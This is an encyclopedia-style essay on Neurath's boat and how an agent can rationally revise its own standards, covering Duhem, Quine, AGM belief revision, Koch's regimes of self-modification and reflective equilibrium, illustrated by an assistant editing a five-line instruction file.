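# Neurath's boat and the rational revision of one's own standards

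## The ship rebuilt at sea and the problem of judging one's own standards

Neurath's boat compares people who revise what they know to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, with no dock to put into. Otto Neurath (1882–1945), an Austrian economist, social reformer and philosopher, used the image several times over two decades. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted philosophy to work the way the sciences do. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the image popular in 1960.

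Philosophers have mostly applied the comparison to beliefs. It also applies to standards, but with more difficulty. A standard is any rule, goal, value or criterion by which an agent judges its options, including proposed changes to itself. An agent that wants better standards needs some way to tell better ones from worse ones, and whatever it uses to do that is also a standard.

### The image and its versions

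Neurath first used the image of the sailors in 1913, in an essay on the economics of war, when he was a young economist involved in his profession's disputes over method. Poettinger (2014), in *Between History and Theory*, traces his economic thought in these years and finds a consistent view that no science could or should start from a blank slate. He thought Aristotle, Quesnay, Smith and Sismondi all still had something to contribute, and that doctrines economists had rejected were worth keeping because they might prove valid in a new form or a narrower field.

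Neurath gave a fuller version in 1921 in *Anti-Spengler* (English translation 1973), a polemic against Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*. The sailors can never start afresh from the bottom. When they take out a beam, they must replace it at once, and the rest of the ship supports them while they do it. Neurath allowed that they can use the old beams and driftwood to give the ship an entirely new shape, though "only by gradual reconstruction". The crew can eventually replace any beam, but they cannot replace all of them at once.

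The best-known version appears in the 1932 paper "Protocol Statements". A protocol statement is a record of an observation, and Neurath wanted it to include a name, a time and a place, such as Otto's report at 3:17 that at 3:15 he perceived a table in the room. He was arguing with Rudolf Carnap, a fellow member of the Circle, over whether such records could give science a secure base. In the passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* quotes, the sailors can never take the ship apart in dry dock and rebuild it "from its best components". Neurath added that imprecise everyday terms, which he called *Ballungen* (clusters), are always part of the ship, and that a crew who reduce the imprecision in one place may find more of it elsewhere.

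This picture is gloomier than the 1921 version. The earlier sailors lack only the chance to start again, but the later ones also lack parts they know to be sound. The second lack is more serious for an agent with standards. It cannot first certify which of its rules are good and then build only from those, because it would already have to rely on some of its rules to certify them.

### What Neurath ruled out

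Neurath was arguing against the ambition to rebuild knowledge on secure foundations, which Descartes had compared to pulling down a house and building a new one on firm ground. Neurath thought Carnap had the same ambition in his early work, with immediate experience as the firm ground. He replied that scientists can reject even observation reports, which he called protocol statements. When a protocol statement conflicts with a theory, they may give up the theory or discard the statement, since the observer may have been hallucinating or using a faulty instrument.

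He also denied that any method could make up for the missing foundation. Cartwright, Cat, Fleck and colleagues (1996), in their book *Otto Neurath*, stress that he recognised no guaranteed route from what people already accept to new truths or new refutations without judgement on the spot. In a second essay of 1913, on Descartes, Neurath used the term "pseudorationalism" for the belief that reasoning and calculation alone can settle every decision. When they can't, people need what he called an auxiliary motive, which might be a convention, an outside goal or even the drawing of lots.

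These views did not make Neurath a relativist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied to Spengler that people always reason from some starting point, and that each community inherits enough fixed points from its history to communicate and carry on. This is an effective reply to the fear that, without foundations, any standard is acceptable. It does less to show that the fixed points are good, since a community with bad inherited standards also has plenty of fixed points.

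Paul Lorenzen, a German philosopher who, unlike Neurath, wanted a foundation, used the ship image in 1968 to argue that one could be built. He argued that somebody must have built the first ship, and that if it never touched land, our ancestors must have built it out of driftwood while swimming. We could jump in and do the same. Lorenzen had language and methodical thinking in mind, and the proposal has some appeal for those. But a swimmer who gathers driftwood has to tell sound wood from rotten, and an agent with few trustworthy standards would face the original difficulty again in making that judgment.

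Neurath's ship is easy to confuse with the much older Ship of Theseus, which is a puzzle about identity. Plutarch relates that the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they decayed, and that philosophers disputed whether it remained the same ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by imagining that someone had saved the old planks and put them together again, which left two ships that might be the original. Neurath's question was about justification. He asked what entitles the crew to think that a repair is an improvement when they can inspect it only from the deck.

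Whether the repairs are good is a separate question from whether the ship is still the same one. A crew may botch every repair on a ship that everybody agrees is the same, or may have excellent reasons for each new plank and finish with a ship that nobody would call by the old name.

### From beliefs to standards

Neurath's position extends naturally from beliefs to standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepted claims and accepted standards both constrain the building of knowledge, and both have only limited stability. But a navigator with a false belief about the depth of a channel may run aground, which gives him evidence against the belief, even though Neurath would let him doubt the report of the grounding. A bad standard can escape this kind of correction because it is part of what the agent uses to decide whether an outcome counts as a failure at all.

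Neurath recognized a version of this problem. Late in life he wrote, in a passage that Poettinger quotes, that people must finally reach a decision "not based on a calculus". He thought science could set out the alternatives, but he saw no reason why scientists should be especially good at choosing among them for people with different desires.

A small case makes the problem easier to handle. Take an assistant, built on a language model, that reads a short text at the start of its work and has permission to edit that text. Such a text is an instruction file. This one has five lines:

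1. State only what a source supports.
2. Keep answers under 200 words.
3. Follow the user's stated preferences.
4. Where lines conflict, the earlier prevails.
5. Change a line only if the change serves the other lines better.

Each line is a standard. Line 5 is also a revision rule, a standard for when another standard may change. Suppose a user asks for long answers. Lines 2 and 3 now conflict, and under line 4 the assistant keeps to 200 words. It might then consider a new line 2: "Keep answers under 200 words unless the user asks for more." Under line 5, it must check this change against the other lines. The new wording serves line 3 better and doesn't harm line 1, since a longer answer leaves more room to set out what the sources support, so the assistant makes the change. It used neither version of line 2 to decide, just as the sailors stand on the other planks while they replace one.

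Now suppose the user proposes a different line 5: "Change a line whenever the user would like the change." What standard should the assistant use to judge the proposal?

It could use its current line 5 and ask whether the new rule serves lines 1 to 4 better. It would probably conclude that the new rule does not, because a user who dislikes line 1 could then have that line deleted. That conclusion may well be right, but the argument for it looks circular. Anyone who doubts that the current line 5 is a good rule for deciding about changes will learn little from being told that the proposal fails by that rule.

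Or it could judge the change by the proposed line itself. The user would like the change, so the change passes. But almost any revision rule passes when judged by itself, including "Accept every proposal". One exception is "Never change a line", since adopting it would be a change, and once adopted it would forbid its own removal. Because so few rules fail this test, passing it gives no reason to prefer the proposed line to another.

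The remaining possibility is to use a third standard, such as "Adopt whichever revision rule leads to the fewest unsupported statements over a month of work." Somebody still has to choose this standard, even though it sounds more neutral than either rival. A user who cares more about being obeyed than about being well informed will want to know why it should settle the matter. If the assistant answers with a fourth standard, the user can ask the same question about that one, which starts a regress.

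None of these three options is comfortable. For the change to line 2, the assistant found a tolerable form of the third by using standards it already held and could examine later. That approach works less well for line 5. The assistant can still rely on lines 1 to 4, but the instruction to rely on them, and to treat service to them as the test, comes from line 5 itself.

### What a system changes when it changes itself

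Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, offers a vocabulary that makes the difficulty more exact. Koch works between the philosophy of AI and the philosophy of cognition, and he wants a classification that fits people and machines alike. He describes the organisation of a system at a given time as a triple, O = (Φ, M, N). Φ is the set of functional rules, the structures that constrain what the system does, ordered from the most local (R0) to the most abstract. M is the set of modification mechanisms, which can transform rules. N is the evaluation criterion, or several criteria, by which the system selects or judges a transformation. A single change to a rule R then has the form

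R(t+1) = M(R(t), N(t), W(t)),

where W is the state of the surrounding world. The ordinary training of a neural network shows the parts separately: the weights are rules, the optimiser that adjusts them is a mechanism, and the loss function, which measures error, is the criterion.

Koch sorts changes into four regimes by the deepest thing they reach. The last column below applies his scheme to the instruction file.

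| Regime | What changes | Koch's illustration | The five-line file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed | Nothing in the organisation | An automaton with a fixed transition table | The assistant answers a question |
| 2. Local | A low-level rule | A conditioned association grows stronger | The limit in line 2 becomes 150 words |
| 3. Structural | A control rule or a mechanism | A person changes the rule for sorting a pack of cards | In line 4, the later line now prevails |
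| 4. Evaluative | The criterion for judging changes | An experience transforms someone's preferences | Line 5 gets a new wording |

The depth of a change is independent of the system's self-knowledge. A change at any level may be blind, or it may be reflexive, by which Koch means that the system's representation of what it is changing helps to bring the change about. A system may also have an accurate description of its own workings that has no effect on them. Whether a system modifies itself depends on where one draws its boundary. A model that an outside trainer adjusts has changed, but it has not modified itself. If one counts the model and trainer as a single system, that system does modify itself, though the model has gained no new power.

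Both cautions apply to the file. The assistant may judge edits by the words of line 5, or it may judge them by dispositions it acquired in training, which line 5 describes but does not affect. Reading the file cannot settle which. One would have to change only the wording of line 5 and see whether the assistant starts to accept different edits.

The table is also tidier than the file. Line 5 sends the assistant to "the other lines", so that when it judges a change to line 2, line 1 is part of the criterion. If it later rewrites line 1, it alters something by which it has judged earlier changes, and on Koch's definition this already belongs to the fourth regime. Koch provides for the possibility, since he lets one component play several roles and expects human criteria to be plural and sometimes in conflict. But the consequence is worth having in view. Where standards support each other, as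 planks do, revising the criterion is no rare and exalted event. It happens, in part, whenever the agent touches a standard that it has leaned on before. (Koch himself finds no uncontroversial example of the fourth regime among current AI systems.)

Koch calls the central difficulty the evaluative lock. Suppose a system replaces criterion N with a successor, N′. If N authorises the replacement, the revision still rests on the old criterion, however different N′ may be. If some other criterion authorises it, one has to say what that criterion is and how it relates to N. Koch considers three ways a criterion might still evolve. The environment may reshape it without an explicit decision. An agent may commit itself to an experience that it expects to change its preferences, without knowing quite how. Or a system that can copy itself may try the new criterion on the copy and judge the results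 by the old one. In each case, he argues, anyone who undertakes or assesses the change does so from some context that stays fixed during the change.

Koch uses the term "local evaluative closure" for the way every definite verdict on a change presupposes criteria that stay fixed while the agent reaches it, though the same criteria may be revised later. This is very close to Neurath's deck, since a standard has to stay fixed only while it is being used. Koch does not claim that this weaker requirement solves the problem of judging one's own standards, and it does not, because a criterion can stay fixed throughout an episode and still be a poor one. He does establish that a guarantee about self-modification always holds relative to some context of fixed criteria, so anyone who offers such a guarantee should specify the context.

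### Terms for single changes and for long series

Holism is the view that statements or standards are tested in groups, so a conflict leaves open which one to give up. When the user wanted long answers, the clash showed that lines 2 and 3 could not both be followed, but it did not determine that line 2 was the one to amend. An agent may follow a policy of minimal change and give up as little as it can. To judge what counts as little, it may need an entrenchment, an ordering of its commitments by how reluctant it is to give up each one. Line 4 is different from an entrenchment because it governs which line to obey today. An assistant could obey line 2 ahead of line 3 while being far more willing to rewrite line 2. An agent reaches reflective equilibrium when it has revised its principles in light of its judgments about particular cases, and those judgments in light of its principles, until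 the two agree.

Other terms describe how standards change over time. Incremental revision is a series of edits that each change a small part of an agent's standards and leave the rest in force. Wholesale replacement changes most or all of the standards at once. Drift is a large change that has built up from small ones, whether or not the agent approved them. For example, an assistant that starts with a 200-word limit and raises it by 20 words every week will have a limit of 1,240 words after a year.

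Stepwise approval holds when each version of the agent approves the next by its own standards. Continuity of values holds when each version shares most of its values with the next, even if the first and last share few. If someone replaces a different line of the five-line file each month, each version has four lines in common with the one before, but after five months no original line remains.

Either of these last two conditions can hold without the other, though people tend to conflate them. A user who replaces one line a month, and never lets the assistant judge the change, preserves continuity of values without stepwise approval. An assistant with a more trusting fifth line could genuinely approve five new lines all at once, but this would break the continuity.

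## Testing one standard while the others hold

The assistant used the other four lines of its file to judge its rewrite of line 2. It looks as if it tested line 2 by itself, but in 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics by itself. Neurath's ship owes a good deal to Duhem. Zovko and Renić (2024) note in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* that the passage about the sailors in *Anti-Spengler* comes right after a remark about Duhem, who had shown that every statement about an event is full of other hypotheses.

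### The Duhem-Quine argument

Let H be a hypothesis, O the predicted observation, and A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions a scientist needs to derive O from H, such as other laws, the starting conditions and the reliability of the instruments. The argument runs as follows.

1. H alone does not imply O. Only the whole group does: (H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O.
2. The scientist looks, and O does not occur.
3. So at least one member of the group is false: ¬(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ).
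4. Nothing in logic settles which member it is.
5. A scientist may therefore keep H by giving up one of the auxiliary assumptions.

Nineteenth-century astronomers took the fifth step twice, with opposite results. By 1845 they knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's law of gravitation predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and dropped the assumption that all the nearby planets were known, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers claimed to have seen this planet, named Vulcan, but it does not exist. This time the law was wrong, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915.

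The first four steps are the same in both cases. Independent evidence separated the two cases, since anyone with a good telescope could look for the new planet. Scientists test a part in practice by checking an auxiliary assumption in some way that does not depend on the hypothesis in doubt, or by combining the hypothesis with different assumptions and seeing whether the trouble persists. The assistant could similarly keep a record of clashes for a month. If line 2 clashes with line 1 on some days and with line 3 on others, while lines 1 and 3 never clash with each other, line 2 is the likely source of the trouble. The record would not prove this, because a bad method of counting words would produce the same pattern.

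Duhem confined his argument to physics and thought physicists would eventually decide by good sense which hypothesis to give up. Quine extended the argument to everything people believe.

### Quine's web and minimal change

Quine (1951) wrote in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that our statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body". He compared our beliefs as a whole to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with something at the edge, we have to change something inside, but we have a wide choice of what to change. We can keep any statement if we change enough others, and no statement, even a law of logic, is immune to revision.

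Quine held that evidence tests science only as a whole. Critics reply that if Mercury's orbit supported every claim that anyone added to general relativity, it would also support the claim that the moon is made of cheese. The weaker view, that statements are tested in groups of some size, avoids this result, and the comparison with standards requires nothing stronger.

Some beliefs nevertheless seem closer to experience than others. For Quine, this only means that people are more likely to revise them when experience conflicts with what they believe. If we walked down Elm Street and saw no brick houses, we might give up the belief that there are some there. We would not revise physics instead, because of what he called "our natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible".

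That is the policy of minimal change, but Quine was describing a habit, which does not show that small changes are more often correct. He also wanted the laws at the centre to be simple, which can require a large change. Suppose the assistant adds an exception to line 2 for legal questions, then one for recipes, then one for travel plans. Each exception changes the file less than a new rule would. After twenty exceptions, the rule "Make answers as long as the question needs" would be simpler and perhaps better, but an assistant that always made the smallest edit would never adopt it.

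Quine used Neurath's sailors in "Identity, Ostension, and Hypostasis" (1950), ten years before *Word and Object*, where Zovko and Renić place his first use of them. He claimed that we can improve our conceptual scheme bit by bit while we continue to depend on it for support, but that we cannot detach ourselves from it and compare it with a reality we have not yet conceptualised. He concluded that we must judge basic changes by a pragmatic standard, namely how well the scheme serves communication and prediction. He repeats the point in *Word and Object*, in a passage reprinted in *Willard V. Quine on Objectivity*, and remarks that there is no "cosmic exile" for philosophers.

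The pragmatic standard gives the crew a goal. It is less helpful to an agent whose standards are in question, who may want to know why prediction should matter more than, say, comfort. Quine took the aims of science for granted, which is reasonable for someone asking how to do science.

### AGM theory

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave minimal change a mathematical form in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Logicians call the result AGM theory, after the authors' initials, and usually present it as a theory of belief, but part of it began in law. Alchourrón, an Argentine legal theorist, and Makinson, a logician, had been studying what a legislature does when it repeals a norm. Deleting one sentence may not be enough, because the rest of the code may still imply it. Suppose a code requires shops to close on Sundays, but also requires them to close on public holidays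 and makes every Sunday a public holiday. A legislature that wants shops to open on Sundays must also remove or weaken one of the other two provisions, and logic does not determine which. Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher, had reached a similar problem by studying belief.

The theory represents an agent's commitments as a set K that contains everything its members imply. It defines three operations.

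- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and whatever now follows. The agent gives up nothing, so if K already contains ¬p the result is a contradiction.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, takes out enough for the rest no longer to imply p.
- **Revision**, K * p, adds p and keeps the set consistent.

The Levi identity, which takes its name from the American philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision through the other two:

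K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The agent first withdraws whatever implies ¬p, and then adds p.

Expansion has only one possible result. Contraction usually has many, because there are many largest subsets of K that do not imply p. Alchourrón and Makinson had already shown that it is a mistake for an agent to pick just one of these subsets, though this may seem the way to lose as little as possible. Suppose K contains ¬p, and take any unrelated sentence q, perhaps about tomorrow's weather. K then contains both "¬p or q" and "¬p or not q". Together these imply ¬p, so a largest subset without ¬p keeps exactly one of them. As soon as the agent adds p, it is committed to q or to its denial. A single revision would thus leave it with a firm opinion on every question it could formulate. Keeping only what all the largest subsets share is just as bad, because after the revision the agent would have nothing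 left except p and its consequences.

The 1985 paper proposes a method between the two. A selection function picks out the best of the largest subsets, and the agent keeps the beliefs they all share. Gärdenfors and Makinson showed in 1988 that an entrenchment can make this selection if it meets certain conditions. If p implies q, q must be at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can give up q and consistently hold on to p. A conjunction must be exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched member, so an agent who has to give up "p and q" gives up the less entrenched of the two.

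### A conflict between lines 1 and 2

Suppose a user asks the assistant exactly which jobs a certain visa permits. The source gives a general permission and nine exceptions, and the assistant finds that it needs 230 words to state them all. If it leaves the exceptions out, it can answer in 60 words, but then it asserts something that no source supports. Three sentences about the reply matter here:

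- p: the reply states only what a source supports (line 1)
- q: the reply is under 200 words (line 2)
- r: the reply answers the question

Lines 1 and 2 conflict only in combination with r, a standard that is not written in the file. Without r, the assistant could satisfy both lines by saying that the rules have nine exceptions and referring the user to the source. Duhem's hypothesis likewise conflicts with an observation only in combination with its auxiliary assumptions. The assistant now learns a new fact, f: no reply can do all three, or ¬(p ∧ q ∧ r). It has four minimal ways to repair the conflict.

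| Give up | Keep | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| p | q, r, f | Answers in 60 words, as if there were no exceptions |
| q | p, r, f | Answers in 230 words |
| r | p, q, f | Refers the user to the source in 30 words |
| f | p, q, r | Looks again for a shorter wording that the source supports |

The last row is not an AGM revision, because in the standard theory a revision always accepts the new sentence. Neurath would have objected, since he let scientists discard observation reports. In this case, the assistant may have been wrong about the shortest possible wording. Later logicians have developed forms of revision in which the agent may reject the new sentence.

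Suppose the assistant looks again and f stands, and that its entrenchment runs q < r < p, so it is least reluctant to give up q. By the Levi identity, it must first contract by the denial of f, which is the conjunction p ∧ q ∧ r. That conjunction is only as entrenched as q, so the assistant gives up q, keeps p and r, adds f, and writes 230 words. If the order were r < q < p, it would give up r instead and refer the user to the source, even though the facts and the logic would be the same. Line 4 could not have settled the choice between q and r, since it ranks only the lines of the file and r is not one of them.

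The assistant must still decide how to change the file. Line 2 covers every reply, while q concerns just one. If K contains everything that line 2 implies, the assistant can withdraw the implication for replies of this kind and keep it for the rest, in effect adding "unless a supported answer needs more". If it treats the file as a bare list of five sentences, it can only keep line 2 or delete it. Deleting the line takes a single edit but gives up far more than adding the exception would. Whether a change is minimal therefore depends on what the agent counts as a unit.

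A bigger limitation is that the agent has to supply its own entrenchment ranking. Gärdenfors suggested ranking sentences by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, but the formal conditions also allow an assistant to rank brevity above truth. It would then drop line 1 without violating any of those conditions. The 1985 theory also covers only one revision at a time. It produces a new set of commitments but no new ranking, so before the next conflict the agent has to decide again what it is most reluctant to give up.

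### When the remaining standards leave a tie

Now suppose that q and r are equally entrenched. Under AGM theory, the assistant should give up both and keep only the weaker claim that at least one of them holds. That suits someone who is deciding what to believe and can suspend judgement, but the assistant has to send the user something.

Neurath's answer for such cases was the auxiliary motive. He took the problem from Descartes, who had advised travellers lost in a forest to pick a direction and stick to it, even without any reason to prefer it, because they would at least come out somewhere. Descartes meant this advice for practical life and thought theory could do better, but Neurath thought theorists were in the same position as the travellers. In the 1913 essay, which Howard quotes in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge*, he argued that "the correctness of each statement is related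 to that of all the others", so that anyone who builds a scientific system must work from doubtful premises.

The motive is auxiliary because it comes from outside the alternatives. Poettinger (2017), in *The Uses of Rationality*, lists the methods Neurath thought people had used to end their doubts, including dice, tradition, instinct and oracles. He believed modern people could no longer rely on most of these, but he thought pseudorationalism was no better. Stöltzner (2001), in *Otto Neurath 1913–1915*, explains that an auxiliary motive adds no new content to the matter, and that its purest example is a coin toss. One of Neurath's cases was the long contest between the wave and particle theories of light, which at times seemed equally probable. *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass* (2001) connects the idea with the donkey in the old philosophical example, which starves because it has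 no reason to prefer either of two identical piles of hay.

Howard instead reads the later Neurath as counting social and political values among the most important auxiliary motives. On this reading, Neurath wanted scientists to debate these values openly, because people with bad aims could otherwise hide them behind a show of pure reason. That is good advice, but a political value is not much like a coin. If the assistant flips a coin to choose between q and r, the user can dispute only whether there really was a tie. If it chooses by asking which reply will make it more popular, it has adopted another standard, and the user may fairly ask whether that standard is a good one.

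That exception matters because Neurath, as Stöltzner reports, allowed the auxiliary motive not only for exact ties but also where people must decide before they have examined all the options. An agent could abuse this permission by giving up the comparison early. It could also forget that it had tossed a coin. If the assistant writes the result into its file without noting that it was chosen by chance, a later version may assume that there was a reason for it. Once other lines depend on that result, the assistant will be reluctant to give it up.

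### Does holism extend to values?

The visa case involved a stubborn fact about length. Many conflicts between values involve no such fact, and Quine thought this put ethics at a disadvantage. In "On the Nature of Moral Values" (1978), he argued that scientists can test predictions against natural events that are independent of their theories, but we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards. He called this the "methodological infirmity" of ethics. In his view, science still has some claim to correspondence with the world, while ethics has only coherence. But he allowed that people who share an ultimate aim can use facts to settle what promotes it.

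Morton White, an American philosopher and a friend of Quine's, thought that Quine should have extended his holism to moral statements. In *What Is and What Ought to Be Done* (1981), he argued that we test moral and descriptive statements together in groups, against feelings of obligation as well as sensory experience. One of his examples was an argument about abortion whose premises include the rule that nobody ought to take the life of a human being and the claim that a fetus is a human being. Somebody who accepts the argument as valid, but does not feel that the woman who had the abortion did anything wrong, has to reject a premise. White allowed that it might be the descriptive claim about the fetus.

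This seems to let people reject facts because they dislike what follows from them, which will alarm many readers. White's example is less worrying than it looks, because whether a fetus counts as a human being is partly a question of classification. A user who rejected one of the nine exceptions to his visa because he felt entitled to the job could not use that defense. Quine's 1986 reply to White was about the feelings. He denied that a verdict such as "That's outrageous" could serve ethics as observation reports serve science. People who witness the same act may disagree about the verdict because they know different things about its background.

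Owen Flanagan argued against Quine's contrast between science and ethics in "Quinean Ethics" (1982). He argued that, by Quine's own account, scientists also rely on accepted theory when they assess an observation, and that moral outlooks include expectations about how people will fare under them, which experience can prove wrong. Roger Gibson, another American philosopher, later defended Quine's view that science and ethics still differ in how they are linked to observation.

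Flanagan is right that groups of commitments containing values can be tested against evidence, but a person can still keep the value when the evidence is unfavourable. Suppose a headmaster approves of caning because he believes it makes boys considerate, and research shows that it does not. He can keep his approval by saying that the boys deserve it anyway. Adams and Le Verrier made the same logical move to keep Newton's law, but they replaced the discarded assumption with a new planet, which observers could look for and might have failed to find. The headmaster's new claim predicts nothing. Holism applies to both cases, but Quine's contrast survives in a weaker form, because it is easier to protect a value than a scientific law without making a new claim that evidence could refute.

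### Reflection from within an outlook

The philosopher John McDowell does not think that ethics needs the sort of outside check Quine found missing. In *Mind and World* (1994) he argues that a decent upbringing gives people a "second nature", a trained ability to recognise reasons that others would miss. People have a standing obligation to criticise the standards they have learned, but they can do this only from within their ethical thinking. McDowell compares them to Neurath's sailor, who overhauls a ship while it is afloat. He does not consider this position conservative, since people may examine one inherited standard after another and end up rejecting many of them.

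Rosalind Hursthouse makes this more of a procedure in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She takes one supposed virtue at a time, leaves the rest of the outlook in place, and asks whether the trait makes someone a good human being in roughly the way that sharp hearing makes a good deer. She names four ends for social animals: individual survival, the continuation of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the social group. One trait she considers is impersonal benevolence, an equal concern for everyone regardless of personal ties. Its defenders would have to show that people who had it could still form the special attachments that raising children depends on, and Hursthouse doubts that this is obvious.

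Hursthouse's procedure lets facts count against a standard, which is more than McDowell offers, but a person's existing outlook still determines what counts as good functioning. A slaveholder might report that obedience in slaves keeps his society running smoothly. Hursthouse can answer that, on her account, the assessment must also include the slaves' own pain and enjoyment. But the slaveholder has to count these first, and his habit of not counting them is part of the outlook he relies on to make the assessment.

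### What could count against a value

The closest equivalent to a failed prediction is probably the discovery that an agent cannot do what its standards require. In the visa case, 230 words could not fit into 200, however the assistant's standards were worded. Such discoveries are largely independent of the agent's values, but they do not solve Duhem's problem, because finding that standards cannot all be met does not show which one should be revised.

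A second kind of evidence concerns whether a standard serves its purpose. Line 2 presumably exists because somebody thought that short answers help readers. If readers of short answers keep coming back with the same question, that is evidence against this belief, and therefore against line 2. This test works well for standards that serve a further end, but it doesn't work for an end that an agent values for its own sake.

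An agent can test a standard against its reactions to particular cases, as philosophers do when they seek reflective equilibrium, and against its experience of living by the standard for some time. A man who has put his career before everything else may find at fifty that he regrets it, in which case his prediction about his own life has failed. Regret can be good evidence, but a standard also shapes the person who follows it. Another man with the same career might have lost all interest in the things he gave up, and his contentment would be weak evidence that he chose well.

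An agent can improve its chances of revising a standard well by deciding beforehand what would count as failure. When the assistant relaxes line 2, it could add a note to restore the old limit if more than one in five users who receive a long answer ask for a summary. The change then rests on a prediction that users can refute, and the assistant can't decide afterward that requests for summaries were a sign of success. The test relies on the standard in line 3, that users' preferences matter, which stays fixed while the test runs.

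### Whether the image leaves out practice

Zovko and Renić, of the University of Zadar, think the comparison is wrong about how ships are repaired. They write that a ship would sink if its crew removed a plank on the open sea, and that every sailor knows repairs need a dock. They find it odd that two empiricists would explain knowledge with a picture so remote from experience, and they note that Neurath spent most of his life in a mountainous country.

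Sailors have made serious repairs at sea. When James Cook's *Endeavour* struck the Great Barrier Reef in 1770, the crew hauled a sail packed with wool and oakum under the hull, and the water pressed it into the leak. That kept the ship afloat until they could beach it and mend it properly, which took several weeks. So the story supports both sides. It also suggests a distinction Neurath did not draw, between planks a crew can take out at leisure and planks below the waterline. For the assistant, line 2 is the first kind and line 1 is the second, because an hour without line 1 could do damage that no later edit would repair.

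The file also has something like a dock, because the assistant can test an edit on a copy while it keeps working from the original. It therefore never has to work with one of its standards missing. But, as Koch points out about such copies, somebody still has to judge the results by standards already in use. Neurath's image is about this reliance on existing standards, which even a real dock would not remove.

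Neurath's sailors are also in constant contact with the sea. In his 1944 version, which Poettinger translates, the crew rebuild amid storms, must take care not to open a dangerous leak, and do not always agree about the new design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neurath made successful prediction the goal of science and the key to its practical use.

Zovko and Renić are more persuasive on how the crew decide. Neurath left scientists to settle by discussion which statements to accept, and Zovko and Renić object that expert agreement does not make a claim reasonable. Science has some protection against this problem, because scientists who agree on a false claim will run into observations that contradict it. A community that agrees on a bad value may meet no such obstacle for generations, while other people are harmed. Those people's complaints will correct the value only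 if the community already has some standard that makes it listen to them, as the assistant does in line 3.

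## Adjusting rules and case judgments to each other

When a rule gives a result that seems wrong in a case, either the rule or the judgment about the case may be mistaken. In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" for agreement between rules and such judgments, but he credited the method of adjusting each to the other to Nelson Goodman, who had been writing about logic.

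### Goodman's circle

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. He concluded that rules and particular inferences justify each other, because people can recognise a valid rule only by the inferences they already find good. People should amend a rule that permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend.

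Suppose a student believes that if all A are B, and some B are C, then some A are C. A friend points out that all dogs are mammals and some mammals are cats. The student refuses to conclude that some dogs are cats, so she gives up the rule. Later she sees a wet street and infers that it has rained, since rain makes streets wet. But she has a rule against inferring p from "if p, then q" and q, and she is surer of that rule than of her inference, so she withdraws the inference.

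Goodman admitted that this reasoning is circular but called the circle virtuous. It is better than judging line 5 of the assistant's file by line 5, because the student never uses a rule to justify itself. But both of Goodman's instructions depend on what people are unwilling to give up, which amounts to entrenchment, and he did not explain what makes one person's unwillingness better than another's.

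### Considered judgments and provisional fixed points

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls tested principles for a just society against what people already think about justice. He wanted to use only considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a judgment counts as considered if the person making it is able to judge the matter, is in suitable circumstances to do so, and wants to get it right. This excludes the judgments of people who are ignorant of the facts, frightened, or likely to gain from one of the answers.

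Rawls also let people discard judgments in which they have little confidence. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that people may well reject a hesitant judgment after reflection, but that this is no reason to exclude it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone on the far right who feels a faint attraction to equality and liberty. If he discards that feeling because it is faint, he loses the one judgment that might have corrected the others.

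Considered judgments can be about single cases or more general matters. Rawls treated the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust as "provisional fixed points". Any acceptable principle has to fit them for now, though later reflection could overturn them. They are like the planks Neurath's sailors stand on during a repair. The assistant could treat its judgment that the answer to the visa question must include all nine exceptions in the same way. It would then reject any new rule on length that required it to leave some out, unless it found a reason to think the judgment was mistaken.

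### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Someone who only looks for principles that fit her first judgments, and corrects a few irregularities in those judgments, reaches a narrow equilibrium. It may be no more than an orderly statement of her prejudices. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, which she reaches only after considering every principle she might plausibly adopt and the arguments for and against each. He doubted that anyone could do this completely.

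Norman Daniels, another American philosopher, developed the wide version in 1979. He described three sets of beliefs that have to fit together: considered judgments, principles, and background theories about topics like the nature of persons and how society works. The background theories are supposed to give people a reason to prefer one principle to another that fits their judgments equally well.

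Background theories can do this only if they have some support of their own. Suppose the assistant judges that long answers are bad, and defends line 2 with the theory that readers lose interest after 200 words. If it bases the theory on records of how far people read, it has found new support for line 2. If its only evidence is its dislike of long answers, it has counted the same judgment twice. Daniels therefore proposed an independence constraint, which requires the judgments that support the background theories to differ, at least in part, from those that support the principles.

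Michael DePaul, an American philosopher who wrote a book on the method, thought the constraint superfluous. He argued that someone who invents theories to suit her moral judgments is not seeking reflective equilibrium. But people often invent theories this way without noticing. Daniels also worried about principles that fit the known cases by accident, much as a false scientific law may fit the observations made so far. DePaul replied that considering more cases could expose such accidents. Margaret Holmgren suggested using both checks, which seems sensible, since neither will catch everything.

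### How much protection first judgments deserve

Catherine Elgin, an American philosopher who had worked with Goodman, gives people's initial commitments "a presumption in their favor". People can always make their beliefs cohere by ignoring whatever does not fit. Elgin thinks the initial commitments guard against this by tying the result to something outside the finished system.

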